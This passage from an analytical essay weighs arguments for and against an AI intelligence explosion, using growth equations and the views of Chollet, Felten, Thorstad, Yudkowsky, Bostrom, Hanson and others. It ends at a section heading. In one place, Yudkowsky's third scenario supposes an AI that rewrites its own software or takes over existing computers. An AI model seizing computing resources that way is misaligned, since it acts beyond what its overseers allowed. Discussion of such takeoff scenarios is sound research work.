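The explanation is that β covers more in an equation of that kind. Without a separate term for effort, the exponent on A has to include every effect of a higher technology level on progress, including the extra research labour it makes available. The equation's β is then the difficulty of new ideas minus the contribution of the extra labour, which is β−λ in Jones's terms. This is −0.2 in the accelerating case and 0.3 in the slowing case, so the rule that a positive value prevents an explosion is right for both. If an author instead leaves effort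 out because it is constant, the equation describes the fixed-effort rows of the table, where growth also slows whenever β is positive.

### The assumptions behind the loop

The condition that r exceed 1 follows from the equations by simple algebra, so anyone who doubts it must doubt that the equations describe AI research. E = kA has no term for human researchers, so it applies only if AI does all the work. While people still do some of it, doubling the technology may fall well short of doubling total effort, depending on how easily AI can make up for a shortage of people.

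Even with full automation, effort might not be proportional to the technology level. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* considers two ways in which software can improve. If AI systems need less compute to run, proportionality is easy to justify, because the same computers can run proportionally more researchers. If they need less compute to train, a developer can use the saved compute to build a more capable system, but this yields better researchers rather than more of them. E = kA then holds only if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the efficiency gain, an assumption the paper calls "potentially questionable". The actual increase could be smaller, or it could be larger if a brilliant researcher can achieve things that no number of mediocre ones could.

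The model also treats research labour as the only input that matters. Epoch AI notes that experiments probably contribute a good deal to progress in software, and that better software may not much reduce the computing power experiments need. If so, the simple loop overstates the case for an explosion. Assuming a fixed stock of computers understates it, since research effort could grow faster than software efficiency if developers kept adding computers.

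The equations also leave out any delay. In them, a software improvement adds to research effort as soon as someone discovers it, whereas in practice a developer may have to train a new model first. Ord shows that with a fixed delay, growth can still be super-exponential but can never reach a singularity.

Finally, every accelerating case in the model ends in a singularity because λ and β are constants and the model uses simple powers of A and E. Ord points out that other equations allow acceleration without a singularity. For example, if the percentage rate of progress rises with the logarithm of A instead of a power of A, doublings get shorter forever but the technology level stays finite on every date.

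The exponents could also change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, in which a loop accelerates for a while and then weakens, for example because AI has already improved the parts of the software it is good at improving and the remaining parts limit further progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* expects r to fall below 1 eventually, because computation has physical limits. How much this matters depends on when it happens. In the worked example, ten doublings with r at 1.5 would already have improved the technology a thousandfold in under six years. But the paper notes that economists have tested such models mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in those ten doublings.

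## Arguments that diminishing returns rule out an explosion

The common argument against an intelligence explosion is short enough to write out in full:

1. Each further unit of AI research effort achieves less than the one before.
2. Any process with diminishing returns slows down.
3. So AI that improves itself will slow down.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and many people on both sides accept that research effort has diminishing returns. But the premise that any process with diminishing returns slows down is false. In the worked example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, both kinds of returns diminish, yet each doubling of the technology takes less time than the last.

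The false premise is easy to believe because it holds whenever effort is fixed, as in many familiar cases. A student who revises for ten hours learns less in the tenth hour than in the first, and what she learns doesn't give her more hours to revise. A sceptic can avoid the mistake by making the stronger claim that returns to AI research diminish fast enough to outweigh the extra effort that better AI supplies. The best-known critics differ in which of these claims they make, and Paul Allen, the earliest, makes neither.

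### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near", a response to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected a singularity around 2045. In a passage reproduced on the argument-mapping website *Existential risk from AI*, they argued that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the "complexity brake" and thought it was already slowing brain science, where understanding was "getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011).

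The brake amounts to a positive difficulty exponent, β, but Allen and Greaves did not apply it to AI that improves itself. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* reconstructs their argument step by step. Human-level AI requires software as well as hardware, and to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all of these unlikely by 2045, partly because of the brake. People do all the research in this argument, so it concerns when a feedback loop might begin, not what the loop would do afterwards. Allen and Greaves even supposed that a singularity "might one day occur".

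These arguments therefore do not rely on the false premise. Their weakness is that they lack measurements. AI Impacts points out that slow progress with a long way to go can still meet a particular deadline, and that nobody can tell whether it will without comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI. Allen and Greaves also thought advanced software would require a prior scientific understanding of human cognition, but the models that now write most of Anthropic's code came from training very large neural networks without that understanding.

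*Kurzweil responds* (Kurzweil, 2011) appeared within about a week and complained that Allen appeared not to have read Kurzweil's book. A blog post, *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), quotes the more substantial parts of the exchange at length. Allen had objected that technological trends "work until they don't". Kurzweil answered that particular technologies reach their limits while the broader trend continues. His example was that engineers in the 1950s could make vacuum tubes only so small, and the pressure to find a replacement grew as they neared that limit. He also argued that the brain's complexity is limited because its design has to fit in the genome. He said that massive repetition produces its roughly 100 trillion connections from only tens of millions of bytes of design information.

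The point about the genome limits how much there is to discover, but not the difficulty of discovering it, since even a very short computer program can be extremely difficult to work out from its behaviour. The vacuum tube example is a better reply, because it shows how ideas can run out within one technology without running out altogether. But it concerns hardware, and Allen's doubts were mainly about software.

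The two men also meant different things by "returns". In the passage that The Dish quotes, Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" refers to outputs such as the speed and cost-effectiveness of chips. Chip speed can accelerate even while each additional engineer contributes less to it, so both the law and a complexity brake could be real.

### Gains that shrink with every generation

Walsh applies diminishing returns to self-improving AI. He requires only exponential growth in intelligence for a singularity, whereas many proponents predict faster growth. He observes that most AI systems have improved quickly at first and then run into great difficulty. From this he infers that a system might improve itself infinitely often while the total change in its intelligence "could be bounded".

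Walsh's example of halving gains shows that self-improvement can continue forever without leading to an explosion, which is a sound reply to anyone who thinks an explosion must follow. The example gives no reason to expect that the gains will halve, or shrink at any other particular rate, and Walsh does not claim that they will.

Walsh then uses the complexity brake to make a claim that Allen did not. Even if AI systems improve exponentially, he writes, the problems they must solve to become more intelligent may get harder "even more rapidly". Sceptics need this stronger claim because it compares the growth of difficulty with the growth of ability. But Walsh presents it only as a possibility, and his only example is that some people think theoretical physics is in this position. The possibility is enough to refute Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but not to show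 that a singularity is improbable, which is what Walsh set out to do.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) replied with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., whose total grows without limit. This shows that shrinking gains do not imply a bounded total. But the total grows so slowly that the series is an odd example for a defender of the singularity.

Both series leave out how long a generation takes. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. Yampolskiy's gains would then add up to infinity in that time, while the total in Walsh's example would still not exceed 2. The length of a generation depends partly on how much research effort is available, so gains per generation alone don't determine how fast intelligence grows.

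Yampolskiy adds that a better system might make more valuable discoveries, so it is "just as possible" that returns will not diminish. He offers no evidence that the two possibilities are equally likely. He also quotes his own 2015 paper, in which he had written that "the law of diminishing returns quickly sets in".

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) also calls Walsh's arguments "far from conclusive". One of its replies, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that an AI may think up to a million times faster than a person. But a constant speed advantage acts like a larger δ in Jones's equation, so it cannot turn a loop that slows down into one that speeds up.

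### Exponential inputs and linear outputs

Some critics make a more quantitative claim, that exponentially growing inputs produce only linear progress. François Chollet argued this from the history of science in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (Lifeboat Foundation). He was arguing against a common opinion. The essay opens with a 2015 survey in which 29 per cent of the AI researchers who answered thought an intelligence explosion "likely" or "highly likely".

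Chollet regards science as perhaps the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI, since its discoveries help scientists make more discoveries. He argues that science has consumed exponentially growing resources but made roughly linear progress. Physics, for example, advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He concludes that systems of this kind "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice", because of bottlenecks, diminishing returns and reactions from the world around them.

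If Chollet's numbers are right and carry over to AI, returns diminish easily fast enough to rule out an explosion. Suppose that every decade research effort doubles and the technology level rises by one unit. Going from 10 units to 20 then takes ten decades and a 1,024-fold increase in research effort. Going from 20 to 40 takes another twenty decades and a further millionfold increase. The returns to research effort, r, are about a tenth for the first doubling of the technology and a twentieth for the second. An AI that could only double its research effort each time its technology doubled would almost stop improving.

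The weak point in Chollet's argument is its unit of progress. On the GPT-2 measure, for example, AI progress since 2019 has been roughly linear in doublings of efficiency but exponential in efficiency itself. Chollet measures something like the importance of discoveries, and nobody knows how much research capacity a discovery of a given importance adds. If physics made two equally important steps in two half-centuries, each step might have added the same amount to what people can do, or multiplied it by the same factor. Chollet's argument works only if each step added the same amount.

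Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The essay claims that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially in practice, and he replied that the world economy does, on almost any timescale. When one input fails to keep up, people find ways around it. The economy is a good counterexample to a claim about every self-improving system. But it does not show that AI would accelerate, because exponential growth is not an explosion and much of the economy's growth comes from a growing population.

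Yudkowsky largely agreed with Chollet about the recent history of science. He blamed slow progress on bureaucracy and on every new scientist having to learn everything from scratch, whereas an AI could copy what was already known. Copying would remove some of the causes, but it would not make the remaining discoveries easier.

Chollet had written that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had to use ordinary computers for their experiments. He allowed that progress might speed up only fiftyfold, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.57 on research effort in Jones's equation. This narrows the disagreement, because a leading proponent of the explosion can accept strongly diminishing returns to research effort. Growth would still accelerate if β were below 0.57.

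Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, turned the same general idea into an equation. In a January 2018 post for Princeton CITP, the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, he supposed that the speed at which a machine's intelligence (I) improves is proportional to the logarithm of that intelligence:

dI/dt = c · log(I).

Dividing both sides of the equation by log(I) and integrating over time shows that, for large I, I/log(I) grows roughly in proportion to time T. Intelligence therefore grows like T log(T), barely faster than linearly. A machine with an intelligence of 1,000,000 would improve only twice as fast as one with an intelligence of 1,000, because the logarithm of a million is twice that of a thousand. Its percentage rate of improvement would be 1/500 as high.

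The deduction is valid, so the argument depends on its assumption that returns are logarithmic. Princeton CITP supports this assumption with a graph of computer chess ratings. Over more than thirty years, the programs' Elo ratings rose in almost a straight line, while computing capacity and algorithm performance grew exponentially. Felten suggests that designing machines may be like playing chess, with exponential gains in intelligence bringing only linear gains in design ability.

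But the Elo scale is logarithmic. Felten explains that a player rated 100 points above another should win 64 per cent of the time, which (leaving out draws) means odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same 1.8, so a 200-point advantage means odds of about 3.2 to 1, and 400 points means 10 to 1. When a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent therefore rise exponentially. Felten calls Elo the natural measure of skill at chess, and it is for comparing players. But a machine's contribution to AI research need not rise in step with something like an Elo rating. It may rise in step with something like the odds instead.

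Chess programs need so much computing power because the number of possible positions multiplies with every move they look ahead, so searching a little deeper takes many times the work. Some of AI research may be like this, but other parts, such as running more separate experiments, are not. Felten writes "We can't know for sure" and relies on his sense, as someone who has studied the theory of computation, that diminishing returns of this kind are "very plausible".

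Felten does not actually need the logarithm, however. Much weaker assumptions also prevent an explosion, as the table shows.

| Speed of improvement is proportional to | Resulting growth | Percentage rate of growth when I rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| log(I) | Like T log(T) | Falls to 1/500 |
| Square root of I | Like T² | Falls to about 1/32 |
| I | Exponential | Stays the same |
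| I to the power 1.2 | Super-exponential, with a singularity | Rises about fourfold |

A critic who shows that the chess evidence is poor has therefore not shown that there will be an explosion. The square root assumes far more generous returns than the logarithm, and growth still slows down in percentage terms. The dividing line is an exponent of 1, as in the equation for the full feedback loop. (Felten had dismissed the bottom row because growth cannot become infinite, but that shows only that the equation must eventually fail.)

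Thorstad makes a related argument from hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which he expects many readers to find implausible. He concludes that intelligence grows more slowly than computing capacity, so exponential growth in intelligence would need capacity to grow faster than exponentially.

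That seems right about the intelligence of a single system, but the amount of research labour can grow roughly in proportion to capacity. With 33 million times the capacity, a company could run very roughly 33 million times as many copies of the same AI researcher, although none would be more intelligent. The copies would duplicate one another's work, and they might achieve little if research needs better ideas more than it needs more workers. Even so, Thorstad's argument counts much more against a loop that depends on raising each system's intelligence than against one that depends on adding researchers.

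### Harder ideas and the burden of proof

Thorstad is nonetheless the most careful of these critics, largely because he does not claim that the growing difficulty of finding ideas is enough to rule out an explosion. He argues that the depletion of easy ideas would affect AI researchers as well as human ones, but acknowledges that many models of an explosion already include declining research productivity. He concludes that even a small rate of decline, "compounded over many cycles of self-improvement", would put substantial downward pressure on growth.

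This falls short of the common argument, because downward pressure need not cause a slowdown. Compounding does not guarantee one either, because the research effort supplied by AI compounds over the same cycles. In the accelerating case of the worked example, ten doublings of the technology make a fixed amount of research effort 16 times less effective in percentage terms. They also multiply research effort by 1,024, which speeds progress up 64-fold after allowing for duplication, so progress ends up four times as fast as at the start. With β at 0.9, a fixed amount of effort becomes 512 times less effective, the extra effort again speeds progress up 64-fold, and progress ends up eight times slower. More cycles magnify whichever effect is larger, so a decline in productivity that is the smaller effect in one cycle remains so over many.

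Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt an explosion: the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, bottlenecks, physical limits, the hardware argument, and the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. His main claim is that these reasons oblige supporters of the idea to produce strong arguments, not that they make an explosion impossible. He thinks Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers have not produced such arguments, and that until someone does, it is reasonable to consider an explosion unlikely. Princeton CITP also places the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion.

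The burden of proof should depend on the prediction. Thorstad argues against the prediction that a long period of accelerating growth will leave AI several orders of magnitude more intelligent than an average person. Chalmers, for instance, considers a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Thorstad also cites a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Anyone who confidently predicts such things should give a strong argument for them.

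An intelligence explosion in the sense of years of progress within months requires much less. One pair of proponents has in mind at least two or three orders of magnitude, which is about seven to ten doublings. AI software has already become about that much more efficient since 2019, on the GPT-2 measure. Efficiency is not the same as intelligence, and these doublings are not a precedent for acceleration, because they came at a fairly steady pace while companies greatly increased their research effort. But they do suggest that ten more doublings of efficiency would not be extraordinary, although it would be unusual for them to come faster and faster.

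Thorstad's example of world population supports both sides, because population growth is a real feedback process that accelerated for decades before it began to level off. If AI followed the same pattern, Thorstad would be right that accelerating growth does not continue over many orders of magnitude, but the slowdown might come too late to prevent very large changes.

If supporters of an explosion have not met their burden of proof, we should not be confident that growth will accelerate. Confidence that it will slow down also requires evidence, because that too is a prediction about the relative size of two effects.

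### Losses inside the loop

Lambert, writing in Interconnects in March 2026, could watch AI agents do some AI research, which earlier critics could not. He thinks AI will keep improving itself but that the process will be "lossy", with more waste and repetition as companies add computing power and agents. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

Lambert argues that a researcher gains a great deal by directing three or four agents instead of writing code by hand. Some people can get more done with 30 or 40 agents, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for agents every day. The agents are also very similar, so they tend to propose similar solutions. Lambert concludes that the benefit of extra agents will level off, and that the final constraints will be the intuition of a few top researchers and the time experiments take.

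This goes further than saying that returns diminish. If the benefit of extra agents levels off completely, λ falls towards zero, and adding more agents cannot cause an explosion. But the example is about how many tasks a person can think up. Lambert adds, without saying why, that AI models will soon run into the same problem. Experiments in which Zhang and colleagues had a single agent assign the tasks provide some evidence that models can at least avoid duplicating one another's work. Those experiments were small, and do not show that the method would work for ten thousand agents.

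Another of Lambert's frictions is that AI systems are good at improving a single measurable score, while the best researchers combine many ideas and weigh many goals at once. Success at improving one score may not carry over to designing better models. He also expects people to keep control of how companies allocate billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Both points concern how much of the research AI can take over. A loop that includes people may well be too weak to accelerate, but neither point shows that a loop without people would also be too weak.

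Lambert quotes a passage on the complexity brake, according to which patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and have declined since. Even if patents are a fair measure of invention, this is evidence only that output per person has fallen. Total output can still rise if the number of people grows quickly enough, and a loop in which AI supplies the researchers could make their number grow quickly.

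Lambert's *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, April 2025) contains a more useful test. If a little more computing power for research brought extremely rapid progress, AI companies would put research well ahead of serving customers. Lambert notes that Meta had about 400,000 AI chips and used only 16,000 to train Llama 3. The comparison is rough, since one training run is only part of a company's research and companies need customers to pay for their chips. But companies know better than outsiders what extra research achieves, so a large and lasting shift of computing power from customers to research would be a reason to take an explosion more seriously.

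### Returns that diminish fast enough

The sceptics' argument can be repaired by replacing its false premise with a comparison:

1. With a fixed stock of computers, the research effort that AI supplies grows no faster than the technology does.
2. Each doubling of the technology makes further progress so much harder that doubling research effort cannot make up for it.
3. So each doubling of the technology takes longer than the last.

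This argument is valid, but general observations about low-hanging fruit cannot establish its second premise, that r is below 1. If λ is 0.6, a sceptic has to show that each doubling of the technology cuts the percentage gain from a fixed amount of effort by more than 34 per cent. If the cut were 30 per cent, returns would clearly be diminishing, but progress would still accelerate. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) frames the whole question this way, asking whether the feedback is strong enough for a "self-sustaining acceleration".

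The premise also has to hold from the start. If r falls below 1 only after many doublings, the sceptic is right about the long run but has not ruled out an explosion before then.

Even where the repaired argument succeeds, it shows only that progress slows from whatever speed it has when AI takes over the research. In the slowing case of the worked example, ten doublings take 30 years. If the switch to AI researchers made everything a hundred times faster at the outset, they would take less than four months, even with r below 1 throughout. To rule out an intelligence explosion, a sceptic would also have to show that the initial jump in speed will be small.

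## Arguments that a feedback loop is enough for an explosion

Proponents often argue that progress must explode because better AI designs better AI and each round of improvement strengthens the next. Both premises can be true without an explosion. Suppose each AI system takes a year to design its successor, and the systems have abilities of 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and 21. Each system is better than its designer, and each round strengthens the next, since the gains grow from 2 to 3, 4, 5 and 6. But the percentage gains fall from 200% to 100%, 67%, 50% and 40%, so ability takes longer and longer to double. If the pattern continues, going from about 100 to 200 takes six years, and going from about 1,000 to 2,000 takes 19.

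This loop runs forever, but its growth slows in relative terms. To argue for an explosion, a proponent also needs a premise about how much each round strengthens the next and how long the rounds take. Several writers have tried to supply one.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

In 2010 Chalmers proposed a "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems" (quoted in *Why AI may not foom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong). If the thesis is true and people can build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10 per cent more intelligent again. After 73 generations, intelligence would have grown a thousandfold.

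The thesis rules out shrinking percentage gains, so it is much stronger than the claim that better AI designs better AI. But it sets no limit on how long each generation takes, so it can hold in three very different cases. If every generation takes a year, growth is exponential and the thousandfold increase takes 73 years. If each generation takes 10 per cent longer than the last because the next design is harder, growth is only linear and the same increase takes more than 10,000 years. If each successor instead works 10 per cent faster, infinitely many generations fit into eleven years.

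Chalmers called diminishing returns "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle" to the thesis. He answered that small differences in ability can have large effects. His example was Alan Turing, who was not vastly more intelligent than an average person but designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. The example shows that a little extra ability can matter a great deal at the right moment. However, it compares the importance of two people's designs, and the thesis is about the intelligence of the systems designed. It also covers only a single step, taken when the idea was ready to be discovered, so it gives little evidence about whether the fiftieth step would be as productive.

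*Why AI may not foom* shows that proportional feedback can produce slow growth. It supposes that in 2080, after 80 years of research on its software, an AI matches all the world's AI researchers combined. The AI then adds a year's worth of research every year, which improves the software by one-eightieth, so the first doubling takes more than half a century. This result depends heavily on counting the past 80 years as equal steps. If the software had instead been doubling every nine months, as it has since 2019 on the GPT-2 measure, an AI that matched the researchers would also double it in nine months. Growth is exponential in both versions, with a doubling time that stays constant.

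### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the missing premise, about the size of the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", as an open problem in economics. An AI can use its intelligence to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. The returns are the intelligence it gains by doing so, which it can then use in the same way.

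He introduced the question with the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The critical number was k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting uranium atoms. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In Fermi's pile, k reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down.

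The speed depended on when the neutrons came out as well as on k. About 0.6 per cent of them come out late, and the pile needed these to bring k above 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast as it did.

Yudkowsky set out three positions on AI in these terms:

- With k below 1, self-improvement fizzles out, because each linear gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power.
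- With k slightly above 1, AI progress resembles the growth of the world economy, only faster.
- With k far above 1 and short rounds, there is an explosion. The AI rewrites its own software or takes over existing computers, and so doesn't have to wait for new chip factories.

He defended the third position but said he was not arguing by analogy. That caution was wise, because k and the returns to research effort, r, measure different things. A pile with a constant k above 1 grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. In the series 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, the equivalent of k is 3, then 2, then 1.67, then 1.5. It is always above 1, but growth slows because it keeps falling. Ideas may well get harder to find as the technology improves, while uranium atoms do not get harder to split as the neutrons multiply. Whether AI can "go critical" is therefore a separate question from whether its growth will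 accelerate.

*Why AI may not foom* raises two other objections to the comparison. First, we can't infer from the behavior of neutrons whether an AI's doubling time would be minutes or decades. Second, a thinker who runs out of quick insights can usually fall back on a slower, more exhaustive search, so research doesn't die out the way a chain reaction does when k is below 1.

### Evidence from evolution, chess and chips

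Yudkowsky's main evidence was the evolution of the human brain. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, the second step should have taken far longer than the first. He also pointed out that the human brain is around four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses about a fifth of the body's energy. As brains became more efficient, they could have shrunk while doing the same work, but they grew, so extra thinking must still have been worth the energy.

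Natural selection improved brains from outside, at a pace that did not depend on how intelligent they were. Yudkowsky then supposes that a mind improves itself, and concludes that it will either get stuck early or improve explosively.

In Jones's research equation, β is 1 if constant effort produces linear growth in intelligence. With λ at most 1, r is then also at most 1, and feeding the gains in intelligence back into research gives exponential growth at best. Only a curve that bends upwards can put r above 1. Yudkowsky thought the record of brain sizes looked linear or "moderately superlinear", but he also thought natural selection had probably come to favour intelligence more strongly over time. He acknowledged that this could explain the upward bend even if the true returns were strictly linear. On his reading, the fossils are therefore compatible with either a steady or an accelerating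 growth rate.

The argument also depends on what the curve measures. A brain four times as large may be far more than four times as good at designing things, so design ability may rise much faster than brain size. Yudkowsky believed this, and noted that no number of chimpanzees could do a human's intellectual work. But part of the human advantage comes from language, writing and numbers, which let people build on one another's discoveries. If that was a one-time gain, AI cannot repeat it. Yudkowsky answered that AI systems might cross further thresholds like this, for instance by copying skills directly from one mind to another. *Why AI may not foom* adds that evolution could improve many things at once, such as the density of neurons and the connections between them, while an AI confined to its existing computers can improve only its software.

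The chess evidence is more precise but less relevant to feedback. Yudkowsky accepted that exponentially more computing power brings only linear gains in a chess program's rating, but he argued that better algorithms had escaped that limit. IBM's Deep Blue reached a rating of about 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations a second, and the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion. With a fifth of the computing power, the newer program would be favored to beat the older one by about 18 to 1. This is a good reply to anyone who infers returns to software research from returns to hardware. But the comparison leaves out how much work the programmers did, and a chess program does not help to write its successor.

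Yudkowsky made a stronger claim about computer chips, which do help to design their successors. He suggested that any regular curve of rising difficulty that would prevent an explosion would also wrongly imply that human engineers could not have improved chips exponentially. This is a mistake if the engineers' effort was growing, because growing effort can sustain exponential progress even when r is so low that a closed loop would slow down. Yudkowsky knew that Intel's research effort had grown exponentially. His better argument was that chips had improved faster than investment in them had grown, which does suggest an r above 1 for chips.

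He did not claim to have measured any of this, and conceded that his model made "only vague qualitative predictions", which amounted to saying that faster, larger and better-designed minds all pointed towards much faster growth. He proposed that people on every side write down their assumed return curves, so that they could test them against history and rule some out.

### Bostrom's recalcitrance

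Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) put the premise into a short formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of effort going into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the AI does much of the work itself, optimization power rises with its intelligence, and whether an explosion follows depends on how recalcitrance changes.

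One version of this formula is the Bostrom model that Thorstad criticised, in which intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. The outside world contributes a fixed amount of optimization power, which would on its own double the AI's intelligence in 18 months. At the start, the AI contributes the same amount. Recalcitrance halves each time intelligence doubles. The table shows what happens if only the assumption about recalcitrance changes.

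| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | Growth, in the long run | A thousandfold increase takes |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | Super-exponential, with a singularity | just under 18 months |
| Stays the same | Exponential | about 13 years |
| Doubles | Linear | more than 2,000 years |

The formula is a clear way to state the disagreement. But the feedback loop is complete in every row, so the explosion comes from the assumption that recalcitrance falls. A modeller might assume this if they saw that past progress was exponential and treated the effort behind it as constant. In AI and chip-making the effort was growing, so recalcitrance may have fallen more slowly than constant effort would imply, or risen.

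Constant recalcitrance means that a unit of effort adds the same amount to intelligence however advanced the system already is. This is a strong assumption too, although it looks like the neutral choice between the extremes. If effort is also proportional to intelligence, r is exactly 1.

### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson had pressed Yudkowsky on these matters in a blog debate in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are so good at improving one another that it plans to keep them to itself until it can take over most industries. He asked why anyone who would laugh at this business plan should believe the same story about a small team of AI minds.

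Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed. Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed some crucial idea. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He also argued that bursts of mutual improvement are common but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

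The claim that such bursts run out is about how strong the feedback is. If it holds for AI, there is no explosion for anyone. Engelbart's case is only weak evidence for this claim, because his tools sped up a small part of the work and people still did the rest. *Why AI may not foom* describes a programmer who spends 5 per cent of the time looking through code, and whom a perfect tool for that task would make only about 5 per cent faster. An AI that could do every part of the research would not face this limit.

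The need for thousands of small insights is a strong argument against a takeover by one small team, but it weakens the feedback loop only if AI cannot supply those insights. A company that can run a very large number of AI researchers has, in a sense, its own community of tool builders.

Hanson also raised objections about who benefits. He listed factors that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead, including how easily information leaks, whether rivals share standards and whether firms depend on one another for supplies. He thought leaks had kept a single winner from taking the gains from farming and industry, and he expected the same in future. None of this prevents an explosion, because if every AI company copies every improvement within a week, they can all accelerate together.

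In 2013, Yudkowsky drew the same distinction between a "local" explosion inside one project and a "global" one across an economy of AI systems that trade improvements. He thought very large returns would produce a local explosion in any case, because a project a few days ahead could turn its lead into an overwhelming one before the others caught up.

According to Yudkowsky, Hanson expected software copies of human brains to make the economy double every month to every year, compared with roughly every fifteen years at the time. Even if growth then settled at a new exponential rate, it would be far faster than before. Anyone who cites Hanson against an intelligence explosion should therefore say whether they doubt that progress will become very fast or only that one project will pull far ahead of the others.

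### The choice of a default

Aaron Roth's *Takeoff Speed* tested the feedback argument with a toy model, and the discussion it started on LessWrong is useful because the participants agreed on the mathematics. Roth, a computer scientist, began with an illustration by the blogger Scott Alexander. An AI makes forty breakthroughs a year, and each makes it 10 per cent faster. The first takes about nine days, and the intervals then shrink so quickly that infinitely many breakthroughs fit into about 100 days. (Alexander's own dates run somewhat faster than this.)

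Alexander described the loop as exponential, but with these numbers it has a finite-time singularity. The illustration also assumes that breakthroughs never get harder. If each took 10 per cent more work than the last, the AI would keep making one every nine days, and growth would be exponential. If each took 15 per cent more, the time between breakthroughs would increase.

Roth made the assumption explicit in a model where research accumulates at a speed proportional to the AI's intelligence, and intelligence depends on the total research so far, R. When intelligence is a power of R, the exponent r is the returns to research effort. The table gives his main cases, with two faster ones added at the bottom.

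| Intelligence equals | Doubling total research | Growth over time |
|---|---|---|
| log(R) | Adds a fixed amount | Extremely slow |
| Square root of R | Multiplies intelligence by 1.4 | Linear |
| R to the power 2/3 | Multiplies it by 1.6 | Like time squared |
| R | Doubles it | Exponential |
| R to the power 1.5 | Multiplies it by 2.8 | Super-exponential, with a singularity |
| 1.1 to the power R | Squares it | Super-exponential, with a singularity |

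Roth treated the fourth row, linear returns, as the case with no diminishing returns. Any power below 1, even 0.99, eventually gives slower than exponential growth. He concluded that the explosion story needs AI design to be a rare task with no diminishing returns, which seemed to him unlikely and contrary to experience. He mentioned in a postscript that a power above 1 leads to a singularity, but he gave no reason for thinking such powers less natural than those below 1.

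One commenter objected to this starting point. He wrote that linear returns means that doubling the inputs doubles the output, and that it is a mistake to call this "a degenerate extreme case". He found it nearly as natural to suppose that a constant amount of extra research doubles efficiency. He thought a clever trick more often makes a program 10 per cent more efficient than adds a fixed amount of efficiency. The bottom row of the table describes these percentage gains, which Alexander had assumed.

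The commenter was probably the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, since another participant credits the point to "Paul" and Christiano was writing about the subject. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he revisited some of Hanson's arguments in the 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds* and has since replaced Hanson as the leading defender of a gradual transition. If the commenter was Christiano, the objection to Roth came from someone sceptical of a sudden jump.

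Who has to produce evidence depends on the default assumption. If linear returns are the best possible case, any sign of diminishing returns seems to rule out an explosion, and a proponent has to show that AI research is a strange exception. But growth explodes by default if each trick gives the same percentage gain, so a sceptic then has to show that tricks get harder to find quickly enough to prevent it.

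Roth accepted that linear feedback is more plausible if breakthroughs multiply efficiency, which he called "a simple point that I hadn't thought about". This weakens his conclusion but does not establish the opposite one. Both defaults are guesses about the typical size of an improvement, and neither includes a measurement of how much research the next one will take.

The commenter appealed to data from semiconductors, where output had grown exponentially while research investment had grown at a much lower exponential rate, which would put r above 1. He suspected that such returns were common in other technologies, but admitted that the database he had in mind recorded only their performance, not the research that went into them.

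## What the falling productivity of research shows

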